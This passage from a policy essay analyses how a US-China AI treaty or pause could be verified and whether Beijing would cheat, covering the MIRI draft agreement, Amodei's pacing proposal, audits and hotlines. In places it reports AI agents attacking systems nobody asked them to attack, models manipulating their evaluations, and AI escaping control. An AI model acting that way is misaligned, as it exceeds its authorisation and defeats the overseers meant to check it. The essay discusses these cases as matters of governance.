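Some proposals would therefore track much smaller groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a draft agreement under which the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so one unregistered cluster below that size is nearly harmless, but someone could connect hundreds of them. Registration at this level would also cover universities, hospitals and small companies, giving inspectors far more places to visit.

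Researchers have begun to look for ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, whatever hardware they use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some aimed specifically at covert projects. Research leaves even less physical evidence than training, so detecting it would rely more on people.

### Whether layers add up

Dodge and Hochberg call verification against an adversary almost impossible, while Baker and colleagues think that states could become confident in it if the research succeeds. They disagree partly because they want to verify different things. Dodge and Hochberg are right that an inspector could not control how a government uses a model it already has, but to verify a cap on training, somebody would instead need to notice thousands of chips working together for months.

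Combining several imperfect methods could make detection much more likely. If four methods each have a 30% chance of finding a project in time, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. In the earlier calculation, where exposure to an undetected project is *p* × (1 − *d*), raising *d* from 0.3 to 0.76 cuts the exposure by about two-thirds. But the methods would not fail independently if one security service controlled the power records, chose which buildings inspectors could enter and supervised everyone they interviewed. In the worst case, four methods that all relied on that service's honesty would be no more likely to find a project than one. Satellites, foreign trade records and spies are valuable partly because Beijing does not control them.

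The two sides differ mainly in what they assume about access. Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will" and some participation by the countries under inspection. Dodge and Hochberg assume that the Party would make sure the treaty never bound anyone in China, which presumably includes keeping inspectors away from anything important. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question open because they study only what is technically feasible, not what governments would accept. If inspectors could enter military sites at short notice and put equipment on the chips, a covert project the size of a leading AI company would be unlikely to last. Without that access, outsiders would still have a fair chance of spotting a project with 100,000 chips, but might well miss one with 10,000.

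Beijing might grant more access if it cared more about being warned of an American project than about hiding its own. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that a treaty requiring both countries to declare large training runs in advance is plausible if neither government expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that did expect this would have equally strong reasons to cheat and to want inspectors in the other country.

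## Whether Beijing has reason to restrain itself

A Chinese government that had signed a treaty would have to weigh what a secret AI project could bring it against what it would lose if the other side found out. Let *V* be the gain from a secret lead, *s* the chance that a covert project achieves that lead, and *L* the loss if treaty partners catch it. As in the earlier calculations, *d* is the chance that they discover the project in time to respond. If they don't, Beijing gains *V* with probability *s*. Cheating therefore pays when

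(1 − *d*) × *s* × *V* > *d* × *L*,

which is the same as saying that *d* is below *sV* / (*sV* + *L*).

Suppose *V* is 100, *s* is 0.3 and *L* is 50. Cheating is then worthwhile only if *d* is below 30/80, or 0.375. If the project's chance of success doubles, raising *s* to 0.6, that threshold rises to about 0.55. These values are only illustrative, since nobody can measure *V* or *L*, but they help show whether a change makes cheating more or less attractive.

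Beijing's decision depends on its own estimate of *d*, so an American informant whom nobody there suspects may expose cheating but cannot deter it. *L* also depends on whether Beijing expects its treaty partners to respond to a breach, which the powers enforcing Versailles failed to do. If Chinese leaders thought there was only an even chance that Washington would respond, the expected loss would fall to 25, and cheating would be worthwhile up to a *d* of about 0.55, even with the weaker project.

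Beijing could also choose how big a project to run, but a bigger project increases both *d* and *s*. If a laboratory with 10,000 chips had a 5% chance of gaining a real lead, it would be worth running only if *d* were below 0.09. Outsiders might well miss a laboratory that small. At a *d* of 0.05, the expected gain is 4.75 and the expected loss is 2.5, so the project is worth running, but only by a small margin.

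### What would change the calculation

| Situation | *V* | *s* | *L* | Cheating pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.375 |
| More capable covert project | 100 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Treaty freezes China in second place | 120 | 0.25 | 30 | 0.50 |
| China would lose foreign chips if caught | 100 | 0.3 | 80 | 0.27 |
| China makes its own advanced chips | 100 | 0.5 | 35 | 0.59 |
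| Leaders fear losing control of AI | 50 | 0.3 | 80 | 0.16 |

When the chance of detection (*d*) is 0.1, the pessimistic figure used earlier, cheating is worthwhile in every row. It is no longer worthwhile in any row when four independent detection methods bring the combined chance to 0.76.

Being behind the United States has mixed effects on Beijing's incentive to cheat. A Chinese covert project would first have to catch up with the frozen American models, which lowers *s*. But *V* and *L* are both measured against what Beijing would have if it kept the treaty, and a treaty that held China in second place would be worth little to it. That raises *V*, the gain from a secret lead, and lowers *L*, the loss if the treaty collapsed. Salib expects Beijing to refuse such a deal. If Beijing signed one anyway, it would have more reason to cheat than under a treaty that left room to catch up.

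The size of the gap matters too. In *America First*, mtslive argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model. If that were right, *s* would be close to zero for a small secret laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment's judgement that Chinese models can compete with American ones suggests that *s* is higher.

China's dependence on foreign chips makes cheating less attractive. A covert project would have to draw on a limited stock of chips, and foreign sales records would help outsiders notice if any were missing. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial. But the threat of losing foreign chips deters cheating only while China is still receiving some.

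Fear of losing control of AI would be a stronger restraint. A secret lead is worth less to leaders who doubt that their own model would obey them. They would also lose more if the treaty collapsed, because American companies would then be free to build models that nobody could control.

*V* also depends on what a lead in AI can do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say in which abilities, by how much or for how long. A country whose model scores higher on benchmarks still needs minerals, factories, engineers and energy to build drones. China has plenty of factories, so it might get more military use out of a better model than most countries. But a lead that lasted only until the next American release would be worth much less than a longer one.

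### What Chinese leaders fear

The most authoritative evidence is the *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), which Xi gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This was the second of his four points, none of which would limit how capable a model may become. The first was about innovation, and urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". Immediately after calling for human control, he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase that Chinese officials often use about American export controls.

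Xi also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new international body suggested by China, had been set up in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These projects probably raise *L* a little, because the discovery of a secret military project would embarrass a government that presents itself as a responsible leader in AI.

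Most of the worries Chinese officials have about AI give them no reason to avoid a secret state project. The exception is the fear that AI will escape human control, which applies to an army's model as much as to a company's. TC260's September framework listed incidents of this kind. The day after its publication, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that China must strengthen safeguards to keep AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

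Fear for the Party's rule is a more ambiguous reason for restraint. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) cites a September Guardian story reporting that China's spy chief had warned of a threat to Communist Party rule. But a leadership that worries about what chatbots tell the public, or about companies growing too powerful, can restrain the companies and keep the best models for the security services, as the selective enforcement argument predicts. The Party has a reason to restrain its own laboratories only if it thinks their models could threaten it too.

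Concern about AI's effect on jobs has grown quickly in China. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports asking roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. He calls the surveys very unscientific, but several specialists separately told him about the same turning point in the summer of 2024, when a taxi company in Wuhan accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers and an online argument about Baidu's robotaxis followed.

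The government has responded by managing the effects of AI without slowing it down. Its "AI+" plan promotes AI throughout the economy. The plan also called for assessments of the risk to employment, but Sheehan reports that these were not yet mandatory in spring 2026. An arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company may not dismiss someone merely because AI can do the job. None of this would discourage a covert project, because a military laboratory searching for software flaws does not displace workers such as taxi drivers.

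### The drive for self-reliance

Beijing also wants to depend less on foreign technology. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of the Big Fund, the state fund for chipmakers, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI and urged China to master advanced chips and basic software. The CAC's instruction that companies stop buying one of Nvidia's chips fits the same policy, even though it left them with less computing power at the time.

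American export controls, or the fear of a blockade in a war over Taiwan, could be reason enough for Beijing to want its own chip industry, even if it has no plan to break a treaty. But self-reliance makes cheating more attractive, whatever the motive for pursuing it. In the table, an independent chip supply raises the break-even *d* from 0.375 to 0.59, because the covert project has more chips and Beijing has less to lose from sanctions. Foreign sales records would also become less useful, so *d* itself would fall.

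Self-reliance could also give Beijing more reason to value and keep a treaty. If it lets China catch up with the United States, a treaty would no longer hold China in second place. But catching up in chips could take years, and until then Beijing has a reason to delay any treaty that would freeze the current gap.

### Cheap statements and costly signals

Xi can call for human control of AI whether or not he means to keep a treaty, so foreign governments learn little when he does. They learn more from a costly signal, an action burdensome enough to deter a government that plans to cheat. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997. A government can sink costs by paying for something up front, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word.

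A binding Chinese limit on frontier developers would make DeepSeek and Alibaba lose ground to foreign rivals. China has no such rule, and in 2023 its regulators softened a draft that might have had a similar effect. On this evidence, Chinese leaders are not yet willing to give up much to reduce the risks they describe.

But a government with a secret laboratory might also accept a strict limit on private developers, as cover for the laboratory. The companies' losses would show that Beijing was serious about controlling companies, but they would be little evidence that it was restraining the army.

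The most informative signals would be those that hurt a government planning to cheat more than an honest one. Beijing could publish its chip totals in a form that foreigners could check, pass a law limiting AI training by the Central Military Commission's forces, or let foreign inspectors into a military data centre. It has done none of these things for AI, and Washington hasn't taken equivalent steps either. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was easy to promise because neither government is known to have wanted to let AI make that decision.

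### Amodei's proposal and the replies

The debate became more concrete on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

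Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

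*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Bauschard explains that Amodei would have the democracies slow down by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Chip controls help to keep that lead large, which gives American companies more time for safety work.

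To Beijing, this looked like a request for China to help keep itself behind. The foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering", and the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington was seeking "technological hegemony" in AI. The Global Times, a Party newspaper, published criticism from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while asking for limits on its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Stan noted that the commerce ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

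It was not White House policy. On 13 September, a day after the essay appeared, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted there could be some guardrails but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) judged that major US safety laws and global cooperation were both unlikely before a serious incident.

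Some Americans shared the Chinese researchers' suspicion of Amodei's interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) welcomed parts of the essay but observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

A chip embargo can also weaken a treaty by leaving Beijing with less to lose if it is caught cheating. In the row of the cheating calculation where China would lose foreign chips if caught, the break-even *d* is 0.27. If Washington cut off all chips in advance, the covert project would be weaker, so *s* might fall from 0.3 to 0.2. But Beijing would no longer have a supply to lose, so *L* might fall from 80 to 50. The break-even *d* would then be 20/70, or about 0.29, which is slightly worse than before. An embargo reduces the temptation to cheat only if it cuts *s*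 by a larger proportion than *L*.

The embargo could also have consequences outside the treaty. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The lead that Amodei sees as a safety margin might therefore give them a reason to act quickly.

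### The incident channel and the Shenzhen talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, but achieved little. The two governments achieved more when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a new AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents as its seventh item. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing and managing crises.

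The White House published almost the same text but called the technology "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the published text contains no commitments on training, chips or inspections. The incident channel could help if a model escaped and attacked systems in the other country, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. It would be unlikely to reveal a covert project, since each government decides what to report.

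The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi used exactly the same phrase in his July speech, so it is no sign of a new concession.

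Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a third version, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Of the three versions, only Bessent's, if accurate, would bind the armies, and it would limit only how they use AI. The People's Liberation Army could still train a model of any size, as long as an officer stayed in charge of each decision to fire.

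### The December question about a pause

In November, Amodei (2026) restated his plan in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed American legislation with "speed limits" on self-improving AI and welcomed the new incident channel. His third step was coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

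By early December he sounded more open to a halt. He said that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", the world should do it. He thought a pause was very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last, but added that "we should try", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). This is compatible with his earlier position, since he still opposed a pause by American companies alone. But a Chinese official who had read the November essay could still reasonably ask what would happen to the export controls.

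On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether China would cooperate in slowing AI down. Her answer, published by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, was neither yes nor no. She said AI should benefit humanity and governments should judge the right degree of regulation and promptly improve their safeguards against loss of control. She also said China supported thorough discussion of AI safety at the United Nations and in similar forums, leading to a framework with broad support.

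Guo had given nearly the same answer on 15 September, when reporters asked about the original calls for a slowdown. So Beijing was already giving this answer in September alongside the accusation of fearmongering, and after three months of diplomacy it still had no new reply.

### A settled refusal or a reaction to the terms

One explanation is that Beijing has already decided not to slow down. Its leaders want AI for economic growth and military strength, they are behind, and they expect to catch up. Their statements about safety don't commit them to slowing down, and their preference for working through the United Nations would delay any decision for years. On this view, Mao's answer matters because the question was about a global pause and did not mention chip controls. She did not welcome the idea even in principle, though doing so would have had little downside.

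The other explanation is that Beijing rejected these particular terms. Singer thinks its reaction "probably reflects geopolitical dynamics rather than a permanent stance" and could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The terms did give Beijing reasons to object. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that many American policymakers treat AI as a contest won by the first country to reach human-level AI. A Chinese official who hears that message alongside a request to slow down may see the request as part of the contest.

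Beijing wants to work through the United Nations, perhaps to delay, or perhaps because China has more support there than in a club of democracies. People outside China want a UN role too. In a reply to Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute argued that governance cannot stop at a coalition of democracies, and called for a General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI.

The September refusal is weak evidence of whether Beijing opposes any slowdown or is open to fair terms, because it would probably have rejected Amodei's plan in either case. If the probability of rejection was 0.98 for a government opposed to any slowdown and 0.9 for one open to fair terms, an observer who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of settled opposition at 0.49/0.94, or about 52%. The December answer is somewhat better evidence of settled opposition, but a spokesperson asked about a company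 executive's remarks was unlikely to announce a new national policy.

A formal American offer would be a much better test, but no American government is known to have offered China a limit on training that would bind both countries. Trump rejected a slowdown the day before the Chinese ministries did.

An offer that included chips would be the most likely to show whether the terms were the obstacle. Suppose China received a supply of chips that it would lose if caught, restoring *L* to 80, and inspectors kept those chips out of any covert project, so that *s* stayed at 0.2. The break-even *d* would fall to 0.20, from 0.29 under an embargo. If the chips leaked to the secret laboratory and *s* rose to 0.5, the break-even *d* would rise to 0.38, and the offer would make cheating more attractive. The offer would also become less appealing as China learned to make its own chips, so Washington probably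 has more to bargain with now than it will in a few years.

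## Agreements designed for partners who may cheat

If the United States made a formal offer, the selective enforcement argument would raise two questions about the text: whether its limits bind each government's own projects, and what happens to a government that breaks them. Existing AI rules in China and the West mostly exclude the armed forces, so a treaty modelled on them would let governments restrict others while continuing their own military projects. Some proposed treaties cover governments' own projects better, but none includes a convincing way to respond if China or the United States breaks the limits.

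### A draft that binds governments

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do it safely, which the MIRI team thinks could take decades.

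Each government would promise "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. China would therefore breach the agreement if an army laboratory secretly conducted such a run, even if every private developer had obeyed.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
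| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Running a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Legal only in a declared and monitored data centre |

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit. People could keep using these models, but nobody could improve them much. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The earlier estimate of five years assumed slower, more precise arithmetic. Governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips larger than this, though under a timetable in the appendix they would have until the second year to register the smallest of these groups.

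The middle band could be the hardest for armies to accept. A military laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would have to hand over its code and give foreign officials supervised access to its training data. The draft lets officials exempt activities they consider safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but it does not mention weapons.

### Inspections that the accused can block

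An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A technical body under it would collect declarations and coordinate inspections. Both countries would also run their own verification, mostly through their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. Neither would be allowed to hide sites from the other's satellites, and all members would have to offer asylum to people who reported violations.

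This suits governments that distrust each other, because neither has to rely on an international official to decide what it may see. An earlier model, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have shared less, keeping details of declared training runs inside the agency unless the agency found a violation. The draft is a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers.

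The companion text has stronger rules on challenge inspections than the November draft. Under the November draft, a member with credible evidence can ask the council to approve an inspection of a suspected site. If the council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search anyone leaving. A country can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block any inspection on their own territory. In the companion text, a majority of a 15-member council decides, so the accused country could not refuse an inspection, which is also the case under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

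The other side could still learn something from a refused inspection, but not much, since an honest government might also refuse in order to protect military secrets. One alternative is a fixed yearly quota of inspections, which the inspecting side doesn't have to justify and the other side can't veto. American and Soviet negotiators discussed such a quota in 1963 as part of a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Moscow offered up to three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

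### Lighter rules for military data centres

The draft would allow sites that matter to national security to rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but insist that somebody must still check these sites for banned work. They also concede that unequal rules might make the agreement look unfair.

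Another rule requires owners to switch off any group of chips if the technical body cannot establish what the chips are doing, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This should discourage secrecy by an army, which could not keep its chips both hidden and running.

However, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Beijing could veto an order to shut down a People's Liberation Army data centre, and Washington could do the same for the Pentagon. The limit on training would still apply to both militaries, but nobody could enforce it inside their buildings. Removing the veto over shutdown orders would close this gap, but China and the United States, the two most important signatories, might then refuse to sign.

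A government could also move its project abroad. MIRI accepts that members might secretly collaborate with countries outside the agreement. The draft forbids members to fund, host or supervise banned research anywhere, and would deny advanced chips to countries that don't join. If China joined and Russia didn't, a large Chinese project in Russia would be difficult to equip, but China could send the chips for a small one.

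### What happens after a breach

An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. But such a finding also appears to need consensus, so the council could not rule against China or the United States without that country's own vote.

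The draft gets round this by letting any member act alone on credible evidence. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The target agrees in advance not to treat this as aggression.

It is hard to believe either country would keep that promise. Scher and colleagues' precedents include the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. It suffered sanctions but kept its weapons.

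The most credible penalty for cheating is that the other side would resume training, because it could do so without anyone's permission and without risking war. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger penalty, in which each country installs switches that let it permanently disable the other's monitored chips. Threatening to use a switch is more credible than threatening an air strike, but the switch would not disable undeclared chips, and generals would worry about the enemy using it at the start of a war. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that without such switches, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

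The terms for leaving an agreement also affect whether countries cheat. Under the MIRI draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove or disable all its larger groups of chips. A government facing those terms might prefer to stay in and cheat. Finke recommends four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has yet taken to build a frontier data centre, and does not ask the departing country to remove or disable its chips. This would make open withdrawal more attractive than secret cheating, but give the other side less time to prepare.

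### The costs that its drafters admit

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. It would also create tools that an authoritarian government could misuse, such as central control of chips and lists of researchers to watch. They think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more than their plan would. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here, because better algorithms would otherwise let people build dangerous models within the limits.

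They also warned that delay would weaken the plan, and a year has already passed. They assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. On that assumption, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 would produce a model as capable as one that needed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP when they published, which is roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The larger change is that existing models can do more. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. A state laboratory might now make progress by running models it already has, without any illegal training run. The draft bans such research, but to enforce the ban, inspectors would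 have to check what models are used for, which is much more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

### Audits by national safety institutes

A less drastic proposal would let development continue under supervision. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier treaty proposals, with compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and recommended a treaty that would require audits of every model above a threshold set by a network of national AI safety institutes. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

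The treaty would "ideally" cover public and private models, both civilian and military, but the recommendations do not firmly require governments to bind themselves. Each state would be responsible for enforcing the treaty at home, and the recommendations include no penalty for a state that did not.

China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote. They cite research that found five Chinese bodies together doing similar work. One is TC260, the standards committee guided by the CAC. Two others, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have trained large models, so they might audit their own work or a competitor's.

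Such bodies could probably audit DeepSeek, but auditing the army would be harder because the CAC's own rules give it no authority there. Xi could order a military laboratory to admit an institute, and he might want to, since a leader who worries about losing control of AI needs to know what his army's models can do. But the institute would report to the Party. If it found an illegal project and the Party suppressed the finding, Chinese courts and newspapers would be unlikely to reveal it. Washington would therefore have little reason to trust the institute's certificates, even if Beijing found its work quite useful.

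Foreign auditors would help, but institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country. The American institute has a similar weakness at home because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which cannot give orders to the Pentagon.

A lenient auditor might help a country cheat even more than a secret laboratory would. If the American institute judged a new model too dangerous and its developer stopped, while the Chinese institute approved a similar one, China would move ahead openly. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a model as safe, so honest experts could easily disagree, and it would be hard to prove the Chinese verdict dishonest.

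### Agreed brakes

Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs that a dangerous capability is close, and on which development steps must slow or stop when those signs appear. She prefers this to negotiating a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. The signs she suggests include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models trying to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual growth in a developer's use of compute. The aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

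Of the signs meant to trigger a slowdown, only growth in compute is likely to be visible from outside a country. Someone inside the laboratory would have to report the others, so a secret state project could show all of those without triggering a slowdown. The slowdown would also come just as AI was about to become much more powerful, when even a short lead could be unusually valuable. But a slowdown of a few months would give a small hidden laboratory little time to gain on its competitors.

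The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering whose risk group Wagman used to chair, could be a model for applying pressure without trust. Its members assess one another's controls and publish lists of countries whose controls are weak. Banks then treat customers in those countries as riskier, and nobody has to prove that the government intended to help criminals. An AI version could restrict chip sales or cloud access for countries that failed their assessments. This pressure works best on countries that need foreign suppliers, so it would work better on the Gulf states than on the United States, and would become less effective on China as it learns to make its own chips.

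### Hotlines, limits on use and parallel rules

Incident channels require the least trust. On 12 November, seven weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the United States and China were still developing one. If China hid an incident, the United States would get no warning, just as it would without a channel. The more likely failure is that one government doesn't answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

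Limits on particular uses of AI bind the state itself, since only governments have nuclear weapons or launch military cyberattacks. The 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons is almost impossible to verify, because no outsider could check whether software had taken over part of China's nuclear command. But the United States gives up very little by keeping humans in charge of its own weapons, whatever China does. The main danger from a secret breach is an accidental launch, which would also threaten the country that cheated.

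As a first step towards their full agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest building on that statement with a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The victim of such an attack would know it had happened, but might struggle to prove who was responsible or that AI was involved. It would still have its defences and could retaliate.

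Two governments could also pass similar national rules without signing anything, and each could repeal its own if the other cheated. California's safety law and China's draft export controls already both refer to 10^26 FLOP, although neither limits training. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could hold back on its own, and suggests that an agreement between several countries may allow stronger mechanisms.

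Countries have practiced parallel restraint before. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. There were no inspections, and the United States later complained that Russia had not completed its steps. An informal pause in nuclear testing, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958, ended worse. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it began a long series of tests that must have taken months to prepare. Resuming broke no treaty. A country could do the same under parallel AI rules by preparing a large training run in secret and then openly repealing its limit.

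### How much a cheat would gain

A simple calculation shows why the type of agreement matters so much. Let *T* be the number of months before the honest side finds out or the agreement ends. Let *h* be the speed at which the honest side keeps improving its models and *r* the speed of the covert project, both as a share of the normal rate. The cheat then gains

(*r* − *h*) × *T* months of normal progress.

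The small state laboratory in the earlier example moves at a fifth of the normal rate, so it would have to work undetected through a five-year pause to close a one-year American lead. During a three-month pause, it would gain about 18 days (0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months).

Under pacing at half speed, the same laboratory would fall further behind if it worked alone. Only a project moving faster than half the normal rate would gain ground, and a project that large would be much easier to find. But the laboratory could do better by building on models that Chinese companies kept releasing, so pacing does not fully protect against small projects. The formula also assumes steady progress. If AI speeds up its own development, the later months of a long pause become more dangerous.

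Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar conclusion about long pauses with a fuller model. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress came from ideas spreading from the leader. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating after two years needs less than six months to catch up.

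The shorter this time becomes, the more monitoring the two countries need to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact figures mean little, but the problem arises in any pause that lets compute grow, including the five-year one in Plan A. The MIRI draft would let the council cap yearly chip production, which would slow that growth.

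The table ranks the agreements by the damage that secret cheating would do to the honest side, with the worst first.

| Agreement | Does it bind the state's own projects? | Response to a breach | Damage from secret cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, total pause (Scher and colleagues) | Yes, with lighter inspection of military sites | Sanctions, sabotage, force | Possibly years of lost ground |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | "Ideally" | None named | Lost ground for as long as its own models are on hold |
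| Parallel national limits on training | If each government chooses | The other side repeals its limit | Lost ground until it notices and restarts |
| Warning signs with brakes (Wagman) | Depends on the terms | Costs still to be agreed | Weeks or months, at a critical time |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | None agreed | No lost ground; a higher risk of accidental war |
| Incident sharing | Each state decides what to report | None agreed | A missed warning |

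The order is much clearer at the ends than in the middle, where parallel limits that lasted ten years could do more damage than a conditional treaty that rarely stopped anyone. The selective enforcement argument is strongest against a long, total pause, because the honest side gives up all further progress while the other side has years to catch up, even with a slow project. It barely applies to incident sharing, because the United States can report accidents and keep building better models.

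### Too weak to matter or too strong to sign

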